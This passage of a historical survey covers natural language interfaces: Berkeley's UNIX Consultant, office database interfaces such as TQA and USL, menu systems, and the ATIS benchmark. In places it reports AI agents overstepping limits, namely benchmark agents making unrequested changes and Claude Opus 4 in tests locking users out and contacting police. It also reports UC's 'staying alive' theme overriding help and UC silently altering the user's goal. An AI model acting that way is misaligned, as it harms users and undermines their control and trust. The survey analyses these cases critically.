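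The researchers also told three of the models to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organisation or changing anything the user had not named. On a harder selection of 115 tasks, this instruction cut GPT-5.4's rate of unrequested changes from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its success rate fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. The 45 ambiguous tasks counted as successes automatically, so the whole drop came from the 70 clear tasks, of which the model completed 46 instead of 65.

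That is a large loss, but the test exaggerates it because nobody was there to answer the model's questions. A real user could have replied "yes" and had many of those tasks finished a few seconds later. When GPT-5.4 listed all its intended changes before making them, it lost fewer tasks, completing 60 of the 70 clear ones, but its rate of unrequested changes fell only to 13.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody read the lists, so the test could not measure how many mistakes a user would have caught.

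## The UNIX Consultant, an adviser that inferred users' goals

The UNIX Consultant, or UC, was designed to infer the purpose behind a question and answer accordingly. PIQUE, by contrast, could choose between two ways of giving Brown a new manager but had no information about why the user wanted one. Robert Wilensky and his students developed UC at the University of California, Berkeley, during the 1980s. People controlled the UNIX operating system by typing short commands, such as `rm` to delete a file. UC told them which command to type but could not run it for them. When someone asked who was on the system, UC replied that it was sorry but did not know, and told them to use the command `users`.

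### Requests as steps in a plan

UC drew on work from the late 1970s that treated speaking as a kind of action. In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979), Cohen and Perrault proposed that people plan what they say to affect their listeners' beliefs, goals and emotions. Planning programs already represented physical actions as operators, which describe the conditions an action needs and the changes it makes. Cohen and Perrault defined operators for requesting and informing too, so a single plan could include both speech and physical actions. A person who wants a book from a locked cupboard might plan to ask a colleague for the key, unlock the cupboard and take the book.

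In this theory, a successful request makes the hearer believe that the speaker wants something done, but the hearer still has to decide whether to do it. The speaker may not mention the wish at all. *A Plan-based Theory of Speech Acts*, a technical report on the same theory, gives the example "My toe is turning blue", which works as a request to get off the speaker's toe only if the hearer recognises that intention.

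The hearer therefore needs plan recognition, which means inferring from what a person says or does the goal they are pursuing and the steps they intend. In 1980, James Allen and Perrault described a program that did this at a railway information desk. Suppose a traveller asks when the train to Montreal leaves. A helpful clerk gives the time and also the gate, and the program could reach the same reply in this way:

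1. The traveller has asked for a departure time and so presumably wants to know it.
2. The program allows for two reasons to visit the desk, boarding a train and meeting one. Someone meeting a train needs its arrival time, so this traveller probably wants to board.
3. Boarding requires the traveller to be at the right gate at the right time.
4. The traveller has given no sign of knowing the gate, which is an obstacle to the plan.
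5. The reply removes both obstacles by giving the time and the gate.

People can use the same words to ask for different things, depending on their situation. A traveller who asks "Do you know when the train leaves?" wants the time. A parent dropping a child at the station may ask the same question and want only a yes, to confirm that the child knows.

The railway desk suited this method because the program had only two goals to choose between. Computer users have many more goals, but human advisers seem to use much the same method with them. *Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation* (Cheikes and Webber, 1989) quotes e-mails between UNIX users at Berkeley and the human consultants who helped them. One user asked whether there was a network link to a computer called ucb-euler, because he wanted to send mail there. The consultant gave him the address to type instead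 of answering yes or no.

### How UC answered a question

Wilensky, Chin and colleagues chose to build an adviser partly because its failures would do less damage. In *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project* (1988), they point out that users have little recourse when an interface fails to process a request, whereas an adviser can be useful even if it cannot always help.

One of their examples is "How can I free up disk space?" UC's components handled such a question in sequence:

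1. **Language.** A parser turns the question into a meaning representation, and another component makes this more specific where it can. For example, it identifies deleting a file as a particular kind of deleting, because UC stores its instructions under the particular kind.
2. **Goal analysis.** The goal analyser compares the question with stored pairs of goals and plans. One pair records that people who want to know how to do something may ask how to do it and wait for an answer. UC concludes that the user wants to know how to free up disk space.
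3. **Adopting a goal.** UC normally takes on the user's goal, which here means getting the user to know the answer.
4. **Planning.** A planner called KIP looks for a way to free up space. The only one it finds is to delete files with `rm`.
5. **Checking for conflicts.** KIP has a stored warning that deleting files may conflict with the user's interest in keeping them.
6. **Reply.** UC prints "Use rm. However, any file that is removed cannot be recovered."

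The user had not mentioned keeping any files, but UC could give the warning because its builders had assumed that everyone wants to keep their files unless they say otherwise.

The advice itself was less impressive, because a human adviser might have suggested checking how much space was in use with `du` and compressing files with `compact` before deleting anything. UC could explain both commands, but KIP relied on links between commands and their usual purposes, and apparently nobody had linked `compact` to freeing up space.

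If UNIX had no single command for a goal, KIP could build a plan by starting from a similar goal. To move a file to another computer, it found the command that copied files between computers. It then detected that the original would remain and added a second step to delete it.

Goal analysis mattered more when a question had two readings. Taken literally, "Do you know how to print a file on the Imagen?" asks about UC's knowledge. (The Imagen was a laser printer.) UC also had this pair, shown here in simplified wording:

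```
GOAL:  the speaker knows how to do a task
PLAN:  the speaker asks whether the hearer knows how to do it
       the hearer tells the speaker how
```

When a user asked whether UC knew how to print a file, the question matched both a literal reading and a request for instructions. UC rejected the literal reading because the user probably already believed that UC knew how, and so had no reason to ask. It replied with the command. If an expert had asked whether UC knew how to delete a file, the literal reading would have been more plausible, since an expert already knows how and may be testing the program.

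UC could also give a useful answer when a user had guessed wrong. When a user asked whether `rn` is used to rename files, UC replied that `rn` is used to read news and then explained how to rename a file with `mv`. It included both because it had inferred that the user might want to know either what `rn` did or how to rename a file, and a plain "no" would not have explained either.

### Interests that users did not mention

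Marc Luria, who wrote KIP, distinguished between goals and interests. An interest is a general state of affairs that KIP assumes is important to the user, such as preserving the contents of their files. A goal is more concrete, such as preserving one particular file. Luria's *Expressing Concern* (1987) explains that KIP inferred a goal from an interest only when a plan threatened that interest, rather than listing all of a user's goals in advance.

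KIP did not check everything that could go wrong with a plan. Printing a file requires electricity, a working printer and much else, and UC usually could not find out whether these conditions held. Luria therefore stored a short list of "concerns" with each plan, covering the problems most likely to matter. He rated each concern from one to ten, combining the problem's likelihood and importance. KIP ignored minor concerns, passed moderate ones on as warnings, and changed the plan or looked for another if a concern was serious.

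His examples about editing a file show all three outcomes. In each case the concern is that the user may not have permission to change the file:

| File the user wants to edit | Concern | UC's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | Low | Use the editor `vi` |
| One shared by the user's group | Moderate | Use `vi`, but it might not work without permission |
| Jim's | High | Copy the file to your own directory and edit the copy |

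The last answer may not do what the user wanted. A copy works for someone who wants to try a change without disturbing Jim, but not for someone who wants to correct a mistake in Jim's file, because the original stays the same. UC avoided the permissions problem by changing what the user would achieve, and it did not tell the user this. Wilensky and colleagues treat a similar question about Joe's file as an unsolved problem. They write that when the planner fails, UC should go back and look for another goal behind the request, which it could not do because its components ran in only one direction.

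Luria's best example of a threatened interest is a user who asks how to move a file called `paul` to a file called `mary`. UC gives the command `mv paul mary` and warns that the computer will delete `mary` if it already exists, an effect the user may not know about. DWIM would have had nothing to correct, since the command is valid and does what the user typed.

KIP also considered whether the user intended an effect. It warned about losing files when someone wanted disk space, but Luria and his colleagues thought the same warning would probably be inappropriate when someone asked how to delete a file. The distinction is sensible in principle, although a newcomer may intend to delete a file without knowing that UNIX can't restore it.

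The weak point was the list of concerns, which Luria entered himself, based on his own experience and conversations with other UNIX users in his research group. One of Wilensky and colleagues' simple examples is a question about moving a file to a file named `blah`. It carries the same risk as the question about `mary`, but UC's answer contains no warning. They acknowledge that UC's knowledge of such problems was "fragmentary", so it might give a warning for one question but not for a similar one.

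Inconsistent warnings can mislead users. A user who has received several warnings from UC may assume that advice without one is safe. Kaplan had similarly argued that a listener who does not correct a mistaken belief seems to confirm it.

Luria's single number also didn't separate how likely a problem was from how serious it was. A printer often runs out of paper, but adding more fixes the problem. Overwriting a file by moving another onto it may be much rarer but permanent. Both problems could receive the same number and therefore the same treatment, even though a user can safely ignore only the first.

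### A program with its own goals

David Chin wrote UCEgo, the component that decided how UC should respond. In *Intelligent Agents as a Basis for Natural Language Interfaces*, Chin (1988) argues that a good adviser must sometimes volunteer information, correct a mistake or refuse to help, rather than just passively answer questions, and that a program needs its own agenda to do this.

UCEgo's goals were entries in its memory that triggered rules, of which it had about 70. Some goals came from permanent "themes", such as UC's role as a consultant. The clearest example of a conflict between them is UC's response to "How can I crash the system?":

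1. The goal analyser infers from the question that the user wants to crash the system.
2. UC's role as a consultant leads it to adopt the goal of telling the user how.
3. Another theme, which the builders called "staying alive", supplies the goal of preserving the system. Crashing it would conflict with this, so UCEgo adopts the goal of preventing the crash.
4. The user does not know how to crash the system, so UCEgo adopts the further goal of keeping it that way.
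5. UCEgo now has one goal of telling the user and another of not telling them. It looks up which theme takes precedence, finds that "staying alive" does, and abandons the goal of telling them.

UC then replied, "I'm sorry, I cannot tell you." Wilensky and colleagues also write that UCEgo would not adopt the user's goal if asked, "How can I delete UC?"

In an example from Chin's thesis, a user asks how to delete someone else's file without write permission on it, and the program refuses "because that is unethical". The user is also mistaken about UNIX, which requires write permission on the directory containing the file, not on the file itself. The program deliberately doesn't correct this mistake, because doing so would help the user delete the file. Chin uses the exchange to show what an adviser should do, so it isn't evidence that UC gave this reply.

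UC refused to explain how to crash the system because one theme took precedence over another. The people who ran the computer would probably have approved of the refusal. But they might also have had good reasons to ask how to crash the system, such as preventing other people from doing it, or how to delete UC, such as making room on the disk. UC assumed that a user who asked how to do something wanted to do it, which is usually right for printing a file but much less reliable for crashing a computer.

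Chin's other contribution, KNOME, estimated how much each user knew about UNIX. It sorted both users and facts into levels:

| User | Simple facts | Mundane facts | Complex facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A few at most | None | None |
| Beginner | Most | A few | None |
| Intermediate | All | Most | A few |
| Expert | All | All | Most |

A fourth group of "esoteric" facts covered specialised commands that a user at any level might happen to know.

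KNOME could classify a user's expertise from a single question. In one pair of examples, the first user asks how to delete a file, and KNOME classes them as a novice. When they ask what `rwho` does, UC fully describes the list of network users that the command prints. The second user begins by asking about an inode, a technical detail of how UNIX stores files. When that user asks about `rwho`, UC says only that it is like `who` but covers the whole network. The second answer is better for anyone who knows `who`, but a novice who had picked up the word "inode" from a colleague would have to ask again.

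The builders found a more awkward fault when someone asked UC the same question twice and it printed nothing the second time. KNOME had recorded after the first answer that the user knew the information, so the component that removed unnecessary details from replies removed the whole reply. UC's design assumed that users would remember everything it had told them, although Codd had told designers not to assume that people would remember anything from an earlier session.

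UC remained a prototype. Chin writes that it did not contain enough knowledge "to be usable in the real world", and Wilensky and colleagues report no trial of the finished program with users. They concede that it did "little more" than act as a front end to a collection of facts about UNIX, although much of what it needed for real conversation was in place. Their examples show a fault that Tennant had described. Before anyone had taught UC how to print a file, it answered a question about printing by asking the user to rephrase it, although no rewording would have worked.

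UCEgo's builders defended its design by arguing that one mechanism could handle refusals, corrections and volunteered advice, as well as conflicts between them. Few other researchers had attempted this. Cheikes (1992), in *Planning Responses From High-Level Goals*, reviewed more than a decade of work on helpful answers and concluded that most of it had reproduced particular kinds of helpful behaviour, one at a time, without explaining cooperation itself. UCEgo offered a partial explanation, since its replies followed from ranked goals. But its builders had ranked those goals by hand, and the program adopted the first plan it found.

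### Users whose plans would not work

Martha Pollack objected in 1986 that earlier work on plan recognition did not properly separate what the user believes from what the system believes. If a user is following a plan that cannot succeed, a program that considers only plans that would work according to its own knowledge will fail to find the user's plan or will find a different one.

Cheikes and Webber give an example that shows why this matters. A user writes that the laboratory's laser printer is down again and asks for Ira's office phone number. Ira is not in his office. The two people therefore disagree about one step of the plan:

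| Belief | User | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Ira can help to get the printer fixed | True | True |
| Calling Ira's office will reach Ira | True | False |

The adviser tells the user that Ira is out and suggests calling Dawn, who may be able to fix the printer or can page Ira. To give this reply, the adviser has to understand a plan that she knows will fail, identify the faulty step, and find another way to reach the same goal. Giving only the number would have answered the question but left the printer broken.

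UC's stored plans were poorly suited to this because they recorded how people typically achieve a goal. A plan based on an unusual mistake would match none of them. UC did keep track of some beliefs that it did not share. It recognised that a user might think `rn` renamed files, and it could tell a user who asked about a nonexistent option that it did not exist, a correction similar to CO-OP's. But these were mistakes about single facts, while the error about Ira concerned whether an action would lead to a result.

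In Pollack's account, the adviser needed only to work out what the user expected to happen and compare it with what would happen. She did not need a list of every possible mistake, or to have seen this one before.

If a program allows for mistaken beliefs, almost any question could be part of a plan for almost any goal, so the program needs more evidence to choose between the possible explanations. Here the user supplied that evidence by mentioning the printer. Without that sentence, the adviser could not have known whether he wanted a repair or just a chat with Ira, and her best reply would have been that Ira was out.

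### Users who were not following the plan

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox PARC, questioned whether people follow plans in the way that designers of such programs assumed. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. Users specified what kind of copies they wanted, and the system selected a plan for the job and displayed the instructions one step at a time.

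The photocopier could detect only a few events, such as a button press or an opened cover, and not what the users said or looked at. It treated each event as a step in its own plan and responded with the next instruction, which the users took as a response to what they were trying to do. A misunderstanding could therefore continue for several steps before there was any sign of trouble.

Suppose a photocopier is waiting for two people to replace their page with the next one, but they open the cover only to check whether the page is the right way up. The machine detects the cover opening and closing and displays an instruction to start copying. They take this as confirmation that the page was in the right position, and copy the same page twice.

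Suchman argued more broadly that people use plans to prepare for action and to make sense of it afterwards, but decide the details as circumstances arise. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids but, once in the water, responds to the current. On this view, a program may look for a complete plan in somebody's behaviour when none exists.

The evidence from the photocopier applies only partly to UC, because UC's users typed their questions, which revealed much more about their purposes than a cover opening and closing, and UC did not follow them through a procedure step by step. Plan recognition also doesn't always require the details of how someone will carry out a plan. The railway clerk needs to know only that a traveller intends to board a train, not which way they will walk to the gate.

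A related weakness was that UC could not see what happened after it gave advice. The human consultants at Berkeley couldn't either, but they made it easy for users to come back. The consultant who supplied the address for ucb-euler added, "Let us know if it doesn't work," and so treated the inferred plan as a guess that the user could correct. UC had a few ways of using an earlier exchange to interpret a new sentence, but Wilensky and colleagues say that it could not yet take part in real conversations.

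Suchman's study can also support the case for programs like UC. Cheikes and Webber cite it as evidence that people expect the same cooperation from complex machines as from other people. Paris similarly says that when a program answers questions in English, users expect its answers to be as good as its apparent understanding. A machine that inferred goals better would meet more of these expectations, but it might also raise them.

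### Inferring goals with language models

UC could recognise only the goals its builders had stored and warn only about dangers Luria had thought of. Language models have learned about far more goals and dangers from text. If someone asks one how to free up disk space, it will usually suggest checking what is using the space before deleting anything. Measuring how well models infer unstated goals is harder, because researchers first have to decide what users wanted but didn't say.

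The AmbiK tests cover part of this ability, because they include kitchen instructions that a robot should be able to complete from common sense. Older models did poorly on these tests. Bean and colleagues' medical study points to a limit, since a model cannot infer much from a symptom that nobody has mentioned unless it asks.

The agents tested on SABENCH had a different problem. When a request was ambiguous, they often acted on a doubtful inference. The benchmark does not show how often they guessed the user's goal correctly, and some of their unrequested changes may have been what the user wanted.

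Allen and Perrault's method has to change when a program can act as well as speak. If the clerk wrongly assumes that a traveller needs to know the gate, the traveller only hears an unnecessary fact. Some of SABENCH's agents made a similar inference when they added a comment to the internal ticket about a software fault. They may have been right that the user wanted the fault fixed, but the comment changed a record that other people use. Knowing a user's goal does not give an agent permission to do everything that might serve it, and these agents could have offered to add the comment instead.

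An agent also needs to treat users' unstated interests differently than UC did. UC could recommend `rm` and add a warning because the user still had to type the command. If an agent frees up disk space by deleting files and then reports that nobody can recover them, the warning comes too late. The professor who asked for new page numbers had no reason to say that he wanted to keep his lecture notes. An agent that finds a conflict with such an interest should choose a reversible action, such as moving the files elsewhere, or wait for the user's answer.

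Inferring that a user has bad intentions can also do harm. UCEgo's rules could only withhold an answer, and someone who really needed to know how to crash the computer could ask a human consultant. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described tests in which the model could run commands, was told to take initiative, and found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model often took drastic action, such as locking the users out of systems or e-mailing journalists and the police. If a model misreads the evidence in a real case, it could do this to an innocent person.

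## INTELLECT, TQA and USL, natural language interfaces in offices

The UNIX Consultant remained a prototype, but people used several database interfaces at work. Companies bought INTELLECT, a city planning department used IBM's TQA for two years, and a business school tried IBM's USL on its own records. Larry Harris, INTELLECT's developer, argued in 1980 that researchers had no right to decide whether such systems were practical, because only users could. Thompson quotes him in *Evaluation of Natural Language Interfaces to Data Base Systems* (1981) and largely agrees. She thought the best sign of satisfaction was whether people used the system again.

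### INTELLECT and its rivals on the market

INTELLECT began as a research system called ROBOT, which had run in 12 commercial applications by 1979, according to Tennant. It became the first widely available general-purpose product of its kind. INTELLECT could answer one English question from several databases by sending a separate query to each and joining the results. Its makers also added a check, like the one in CO-OP, for mistaken presumptions.

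Copestake and Sparck Jones call INTELLECT "reasonably successful" but expensive, and say that it needed considerable customization for each buyer. Its language processing depended heavily on how the database stored the data, so users needed some experience to get good results. Androutsopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment in which INTELLECT was effective for casual users "with a good knowledge of the database" who asked questions in a restricted domain. Many of the casual users Codd had in mind would not have met those conditions.

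Q&A, a cheap program for personal computers, instead left the customization to its buyers. It sold well, partly because its other features compared well with those of its competitors, but many buyers never adopted the English interface. Sales figures for such products are therefore a poor measure of how many people typed questions in English.

### Two years in a planning department

The best record of everyday use comes from White Plains, New York, where the planning department had a file on about 10,000 parcels of land. Before IBM installed TQA (Transformational Question Answering) there in late 1977, any unusual question required a special program from the city's computing center. This took so long that staff seldom asked. During the gasoline shortage of 1974, they searched the file by hand for gas stations so that the police could direct traffic there.

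With TQA, a planner could type "Where are the gas stations in traffic zone 579?" The system processed the question as follows:

1. It treated "gas station" and "traffic zone" as single dictionary entries.
2. It found two grammatical structures and kept the one in which "in traffic zone 579" describes the gas stations.
3. It worked out that the question involved two kinds of location, a street address and a traffic zone, which the database stored in separate columns.
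4. It replaced "gas station" with the land use code 553, searched the file and printed five addresses.

Damerau (1981), in *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System*, reports what happened to the 788 queries that users typed in 1978. Stanley Petrick, the IBM researcher who had questioned SHRDLU's coverage, sorted them by outcome in *Field Testing the Transformational Question Answering (TQA) System* (1981):

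| Outcome | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 513 | 65.1% |
| TQA could not analyse the sentence | 147 | 18.7% |
| System crash or similar | 53 | 6.7% |
| Program error | 39 | 4.9% |
| User cancelled | 21 | 2.7% |
| Unknown | 15 | 1.9% |

"Completed" means that TQA searched the database and replied, whether or not the reply was correct. For 61 of the 513 completed queries, the reply was "nothing in the data base". Most of these replies were correct, because users had asked about people who owned no property or addresses that did not exist. Counting all 61 as failures would lower the share to 57%. Other completed queries may also have received wrong answers, which this count would not show. Users sometimes telephoned the developers for a wording that would work, which raised the share slightly.

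Some of the wrong replies came from users imitating the system. TQA displayed its dictionary entry as `GAS_STATION`, and users copied this even if their original wording had worked. When someone typed "Gas Station" with capitals, TQA interpreted it as a name, searched for property owned by someone called Gas Station, and found nothing. These users were copying the computer's wording, whereas Watt had expected people to extrapolate from their own successful sentences. The developers changed TQA to display either the user's own words or a variant that it would accept.

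A query usually took about three minutes, mostly because more than 200 other people were using the same computer. Slow replies had used up much of the session Tennant's pilots had with PLANES, but the planners did not complain, since the alternative was to wait days for a programmer. They sometimes used the printed listing instead when they needed a single fact about one parcel.

Use fell from 180 queries in March 1978 to eight in December, and the total for 1979 was 210, which looks poor by Thompson's test. Damerau attributes the fall mainly to a new director, though, who gave the department more administrative work and left much of the planning to outside consultants who could not easily use the terminal. The city was also rebuilding the office. Petrick adds that the department had fewer staff and that the data was out of date because the planners had not supplied the updates.

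People used TQA for real work. They extracted figures for a federal grant proposal, and one planner checked a table for a large report by asking for the area of each type of house in each zone. The fire department wanted a list of tall buildings. When users failed to get an answer and reworded the question, they usually succeeded within three attempts. At a meeting with the developers, users said they would rather see more of their files added to the system than improvements to its grammar. The files of the zoning board of appeals were one example.

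This is good evidence that an English interface could be useful in an office, though it comes mostly from one person. One planner, who started the system each morning and shut it down each evening, made more than half of the queries. The department also paid nothing for TQA, and IBM's researchers kept repairing it, attention that few buyers of a commercial product could have expected. When the researchers reran the failed queries on the version of May 1979, after correcting any spelling mistakes and resolving ambiguities, it handled a little over 60% of them.

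The White Plains records also give a rough estimate of how often CO-OP's check for mistaken presumptions would have helped. In *A Note on the Utility of Computing Inferences in a Real Data Base Query Environment* (1981), Damerau found presumptions of the relevant kind in 257 of the 788 queries. Checking them after an empty result would have produced a better answer for only six queries, less than 1% of the total. Joshi and Kaplan replied that these users knew their data unusually well, and that even a rare misleading answer could be serious. If someone asked whether large businesses paid tax on their parcels in a certain area, a "no" could cause outrage when no such parcels existed. Damerau answered that people who know their data double-check strange replies. Both sides seem right, which suggests that the check matters most for newcomers, who were scarce in White Plains.

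### A trial against SQL

USL (User Specialty Languages), from IBM's centre in Heidelberg, had a harder test, because its users also had to do the same kind of work in SQL. Jarke, Turner and colleagues (1983), in *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, tested it at New York University's business school, on a database of graduates and their donations. The deans and fundraisers who needed the information had neither the time nor the patience to take part, so the researchers hired eight people aged 22 to 30, with a little computing experience, to take their requests and find the answers.

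Four of the conditions matter for reading the results:

- Everyone learned about the database and passed a written test before starting work.
- One group began with USL and the other with SQL, and after about six weeks they switched.
- Both languages searched the same data through the same database system.
- The researchers graded the whole task, which might need up to about 20 queries, as well as each query.

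The two groups submitted 1,081 queries. The counts below follow from the percentages that Jarke and colleagues give for the tasks they graded:

| Result | USL | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially correct | 7 (17.1%) | 19 (44.2%) |
| Partly solved | 14 (34.2%) | 10 (23.3%) |
| Not solved | 20 (48.7%) | 14 (32.5%) |

Among tasks that were completely solvable in the language used, the success rate was 23.6% for USL and 52.4% for SQL. USL could fully answer fewer of the requests than SQL could, but this does not explain the gap.

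The researchers concluded that USL took less effort. Its shorter queries did take less effort to type, but people using USL submitted about 50% more queries per task and spent slightly longer on each task, 120 minutes compared with 108.

Both groups did much worse than laboratory studies had led the researchers to expect. *Natural Language for Database Queries* (Vassiliou, Jarke and colleagues, 1983), a companion laboratory study, had found "some promise" for natural language under certain conditions. Jarke and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of real work and overly generous grading in the laboratory. Their explanation accounts for the low scores in both languages, but not for SQL's lead.

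One argument that the researchers considered before the trial may explain the lead. The restrictions on a partly natural language may be harder to learn than a formal language, because people's habits in ordinary English interfere. Watt had made much the same point about ALGOL in 1965. USL's training largely covered restrictions, ways around them and features that did not yet work. The researchers' own model questions included one about alumni "whose last name is like S%", which mixes SQL into English, so a user would still have to learn some notation to write it.

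The trial does not prove this explanation, because USL was an unstable prototype and a more reliable program might have narrowed the gap. USL's results improved between the two periods, from one of 21 tasks correct to six of 20. By the second period, its users knew the database better, having already spent six weeks answering requests in SQL, but their requests were also somewhat simpler.

The results of the 55-person comparison of three interfaces, mentioned earlier, were more favorable to English, although no interface was best overall. Participants used SQL; the commercial English interface later sold as Natural Language; and SunSimplify, a graphical program in which users selected tables and linked their columns with a mouse. The experiment measured how many queries people completed and how long each successful one took.

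The apparent advantage of English for questions that combined many tables arises because an English interface can supply the links between tables, while a user of SQL or SunSimplify has to specify every one. Its advantage for unfamiliar questions is more surprising, since the earlier systems often failed on new wordings. It suggests that people found it easier to put a new request into English than to work out a new formal query, provided that the program accepted their wording.

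### Sentences built from menus

Tennant's response to the problems he had seen in PLANES was to stop people from typing. NLMENU, which he and his colleagues described in 1983, displayed lists of words and phrases, and users built a question by choosing from them. Androutsopoulos and colleagues follow one through:

1. The user chooses "Find", and NLMENU makes available the lists of items that can come next.
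2. The user chooses "color", "and", "name", "of" and "parts". After each choice, the program works out which words could continue the sentence and updates the lists.
3. The user chooses "whose color is". A new list shows the possible colours, and the user chooses red.
4. The question is now complete, and the user runs it.

The finished question reads "Find color and name of parts whose color is red". NLMENU could process the question because it offered only words that led to a sentence within its grammar.

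Users of NLMENU could not misspell a word or choose a construction that the program rejected, and they could look through the menus to see what it could do. Someone who wanted to ask PLANES about mechanics might have tried several wordings, but a menu would have shown them that the topic was not available. The grammar could also be small, because it did not have to cover every way of asking the same thing. Setting up NLMENU for a new database typically took one to 30 hours of work.

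Users of the menus gave up the freedom to ask questions in their own words, which had been the main reason for using English. They had to search the menus for the designers' phrases, and long questions became tedious to build. The menus also did not define the phrases, so a user who chose "whose supplier status is" still had to know what the company recorded as a supplier's status.

PRE, another system of the period, let people type but accepted only one pattern of question. Users listed the items they wanted, added a chain of clauses that each described the noun before it, and finished with conditions that all described the same noun. PRE's designers claimed that this pattern was easy to remember, but the system rejected grammatical questions that returned to a chain after the conditions. NLMENU was better for newcomers because they did not have to remember such a rule.

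### Why the forecast for 1987 was wrong

In 1985 the consultancy Ovum predicted that by 1987 a natural language interface "should be a standard option" for database users. Ten years later, several products were on sale and some were reportedly successful, but few people used them. IBM had withdrawn its product, LanguageAccess, in October 1992.

Part of the explanation is that new users could not tell what an interface would accept, and the results for USL show that training did not necessarily solve this. But the planners in White Plains coped with TQA's limits, so the problem was less serious for people who used one system regularly and knew the data. It was worst for occasional users, whom sellers described as the natural customers.

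The work of setting up an interface for each database was probably a greater obstacle. To add the verb "exceed" to Masque, somebody had to enter its various forms, say what kinds of things could exceed each other, and name the underlying relation. LDC-1 prompted for the adjectives and nouns that could come before each new noun, and for the meaning of every combination. Someone had to define "large department", for instance, as one with many employees or one that took up a lot of space. Copestake and Sparck Jones judged that fitting a flexible interface to a complex database would almost certainly take longer than learning the query language, and need at least as much skill.

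Setting up an interface could still save time overall if enough people used it. Suppose setup takes 300 hours and learning SQL takes 20. The interface then saves time only if more than 15 people would otherwise have to learn SQL, not counting later maintenance. A single user would almost never benefit, which helps explain why the market for these interfaces on personal computers was limited.

Graphical and form-based interfaces made the choice easier. Software could generate much of a form, and the form showed users what they could ask. To find an employee's manager, a user typed the employee's name in one box and the system filled in the others. Q&A is the most useful evidence here because its buyers already owned an English interface, and many preferred the program's other features. The price of the English interface cannot explain their preference, but the work of customizing it might.

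Forms were weaker for questions such as "Which department has no programmers?", which are easy to ask in English but awkward to express by filling in boxes. If many people had often needed to ask such questions, they might have accepted the setup costs. But Copestake and Sparck Jones point out that many organisations set up their databases for a limited range of queries and did not make access for untrained people a priority. Setup costs and good alternatives therefore seem to explain the weak demand better than the systems' limited grammar alone does, since better grammar would have helped mostly with questions that few offices needed to ask.

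### Dijkstra's objection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought it was a mistake to try to instruct computers in natural language. In a short note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that formal notation is an advantage to its users rather than a burden that machines should remove. He said its few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. In his account, mathematics advanced once mathematicians replaced verbal arguments with symbols.

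He also rejected the idea that a cleverer machine would simply take over some of the human's work, because communicating with the machine is also work, and a vaguer language adds to it. With Codd's RENDEZVOUS, for example, a user might have to answer several questions before the system determined what a single sentence meant.

Dijkstra was writing about programming, where a small ambiguity can cause errors every time the program runs. His argument is much weaker for a planner who wants a list of gas stations. The planner's English question is clear enough, and TQA still produced a formal query before searching. Such an interface keeps the formal notation but has the machine write it instead of the user.

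Formal notation also prevents only some mistakes. An SQL query has one meaning, but it may not be the one its writer intended. Participants in the New York trial failed to reach an essentially correct answer in more than half of their SQL tasks.

Even so, part of the objection still holds. In White Plains, "area" could mean the area of a parcel or of a floor, and TQA asked the user which was meant when the context did not make it clear. In 1978 it asked users to choose between meanings 119 times, most often because streets, neighbourhoods and schools shared a name. These distinctions have to be made before the search, and while a formal language forces the user to make them, an English interface has to detect when one is missing.

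### Chat against other interfaces today

Recent experiments do not show that fluent conversation always beats the alternatives. In the 2025 test with 20 SQL users, a language model saved time but may have reduced accuracy. USL's users had been both less accurate and slightly slower than people writing SQL. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, chatbots helped people no more than other sources did.

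Both experiments used models older than those of late 2026, and neither compared chat with a well-designed form or menu. They are stronger evidence that accuracy depends on the person and the interface together than that today's models would do worse. Chat has a clear advantage when a request would take many steps on a form. For a choice between three known options, buttons save the user from typing and show what is available, as NLMENU did.

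Several obstacles of the 1980s have largely disappeared. Current models can interpret almost any wording, including clipped or misspelled questions that TQA could not have handled. They also learn from text much of what programmers once entered by hand, such as the forms of "exceed" and the fact that algebra is a kind of mathematics. Given the names of a database's tables and columns, a model can often write a usable query without a custom grammar.

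Setup now takes less work, but it is still necessary. Someone has to record that 553 means "gas station" in White Plains, because a model cannot infer this from a column of numbers. Its data also may not show that the city stopped updating the file. The planners had asked IBM for zoning appeals data, and a model still cannot answer questions about those appeals until someone connects the file.

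## ATIS, a benchmark that had to define what requests meant

The success rates of PLANES, TQA and USL are hard to compare because each test had its own users, data and scoring. In the early 1990s, several US research groups avoided this problem with ATIS (Air Travel Information System), a task that tested their systems on the same recorded requests about the same database of flights. Its organisers had to decide what people meant by expressions such as "in the morning" before they could mark an answer right or wrong.

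The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded ATIS as part of a programme on spoken language that began in 1989. The main participants were AT&T, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, SRI and Paramax. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Woods had used airline schedules as his example in 1967, but an ATIS system also had to recognise speech.

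### Recording the requests

The first recordings came from a Wizard of Oz test at Texas Instruments in 1990. Each participant received a travel problem, such as planning a family reunion, and spoke requests into a microphone. In another room, one hidden person typed what the participant had said, leaving out hesitations, while a second turned it into an SQL query using a menu-based program. The answer appeared on the participant's screen about 22 seconds later.

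*The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus* (Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington, 1990) reports 41 sessions and 1,041 requests. About 18% of the requests contained a hesitation, false start or similar slip. When asked afterwards whether a human had interpreted their questions, 22 of 42 people said no and eight said yes. Some of those eight grew suspicious because the "computer" handled garbled speech so well.

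From 1991, five of the groups collected recordings and shared them. They deliberately did not standardise their methods, because nobody yet knew which was best. AT&T's system spoke its answers, for example, while the others displayed tables. Dahl, Bates and colleagues (1994) explain in *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task* that the groups gradually replaced the hidden people with working systems. This was cheaper, and participants were really talking to a computer. But the recordings preserved that computer's failures and the requests people repeated because of them, so a better system tested on the same recording would still receive every repetition.

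### Minimum and maximum answers

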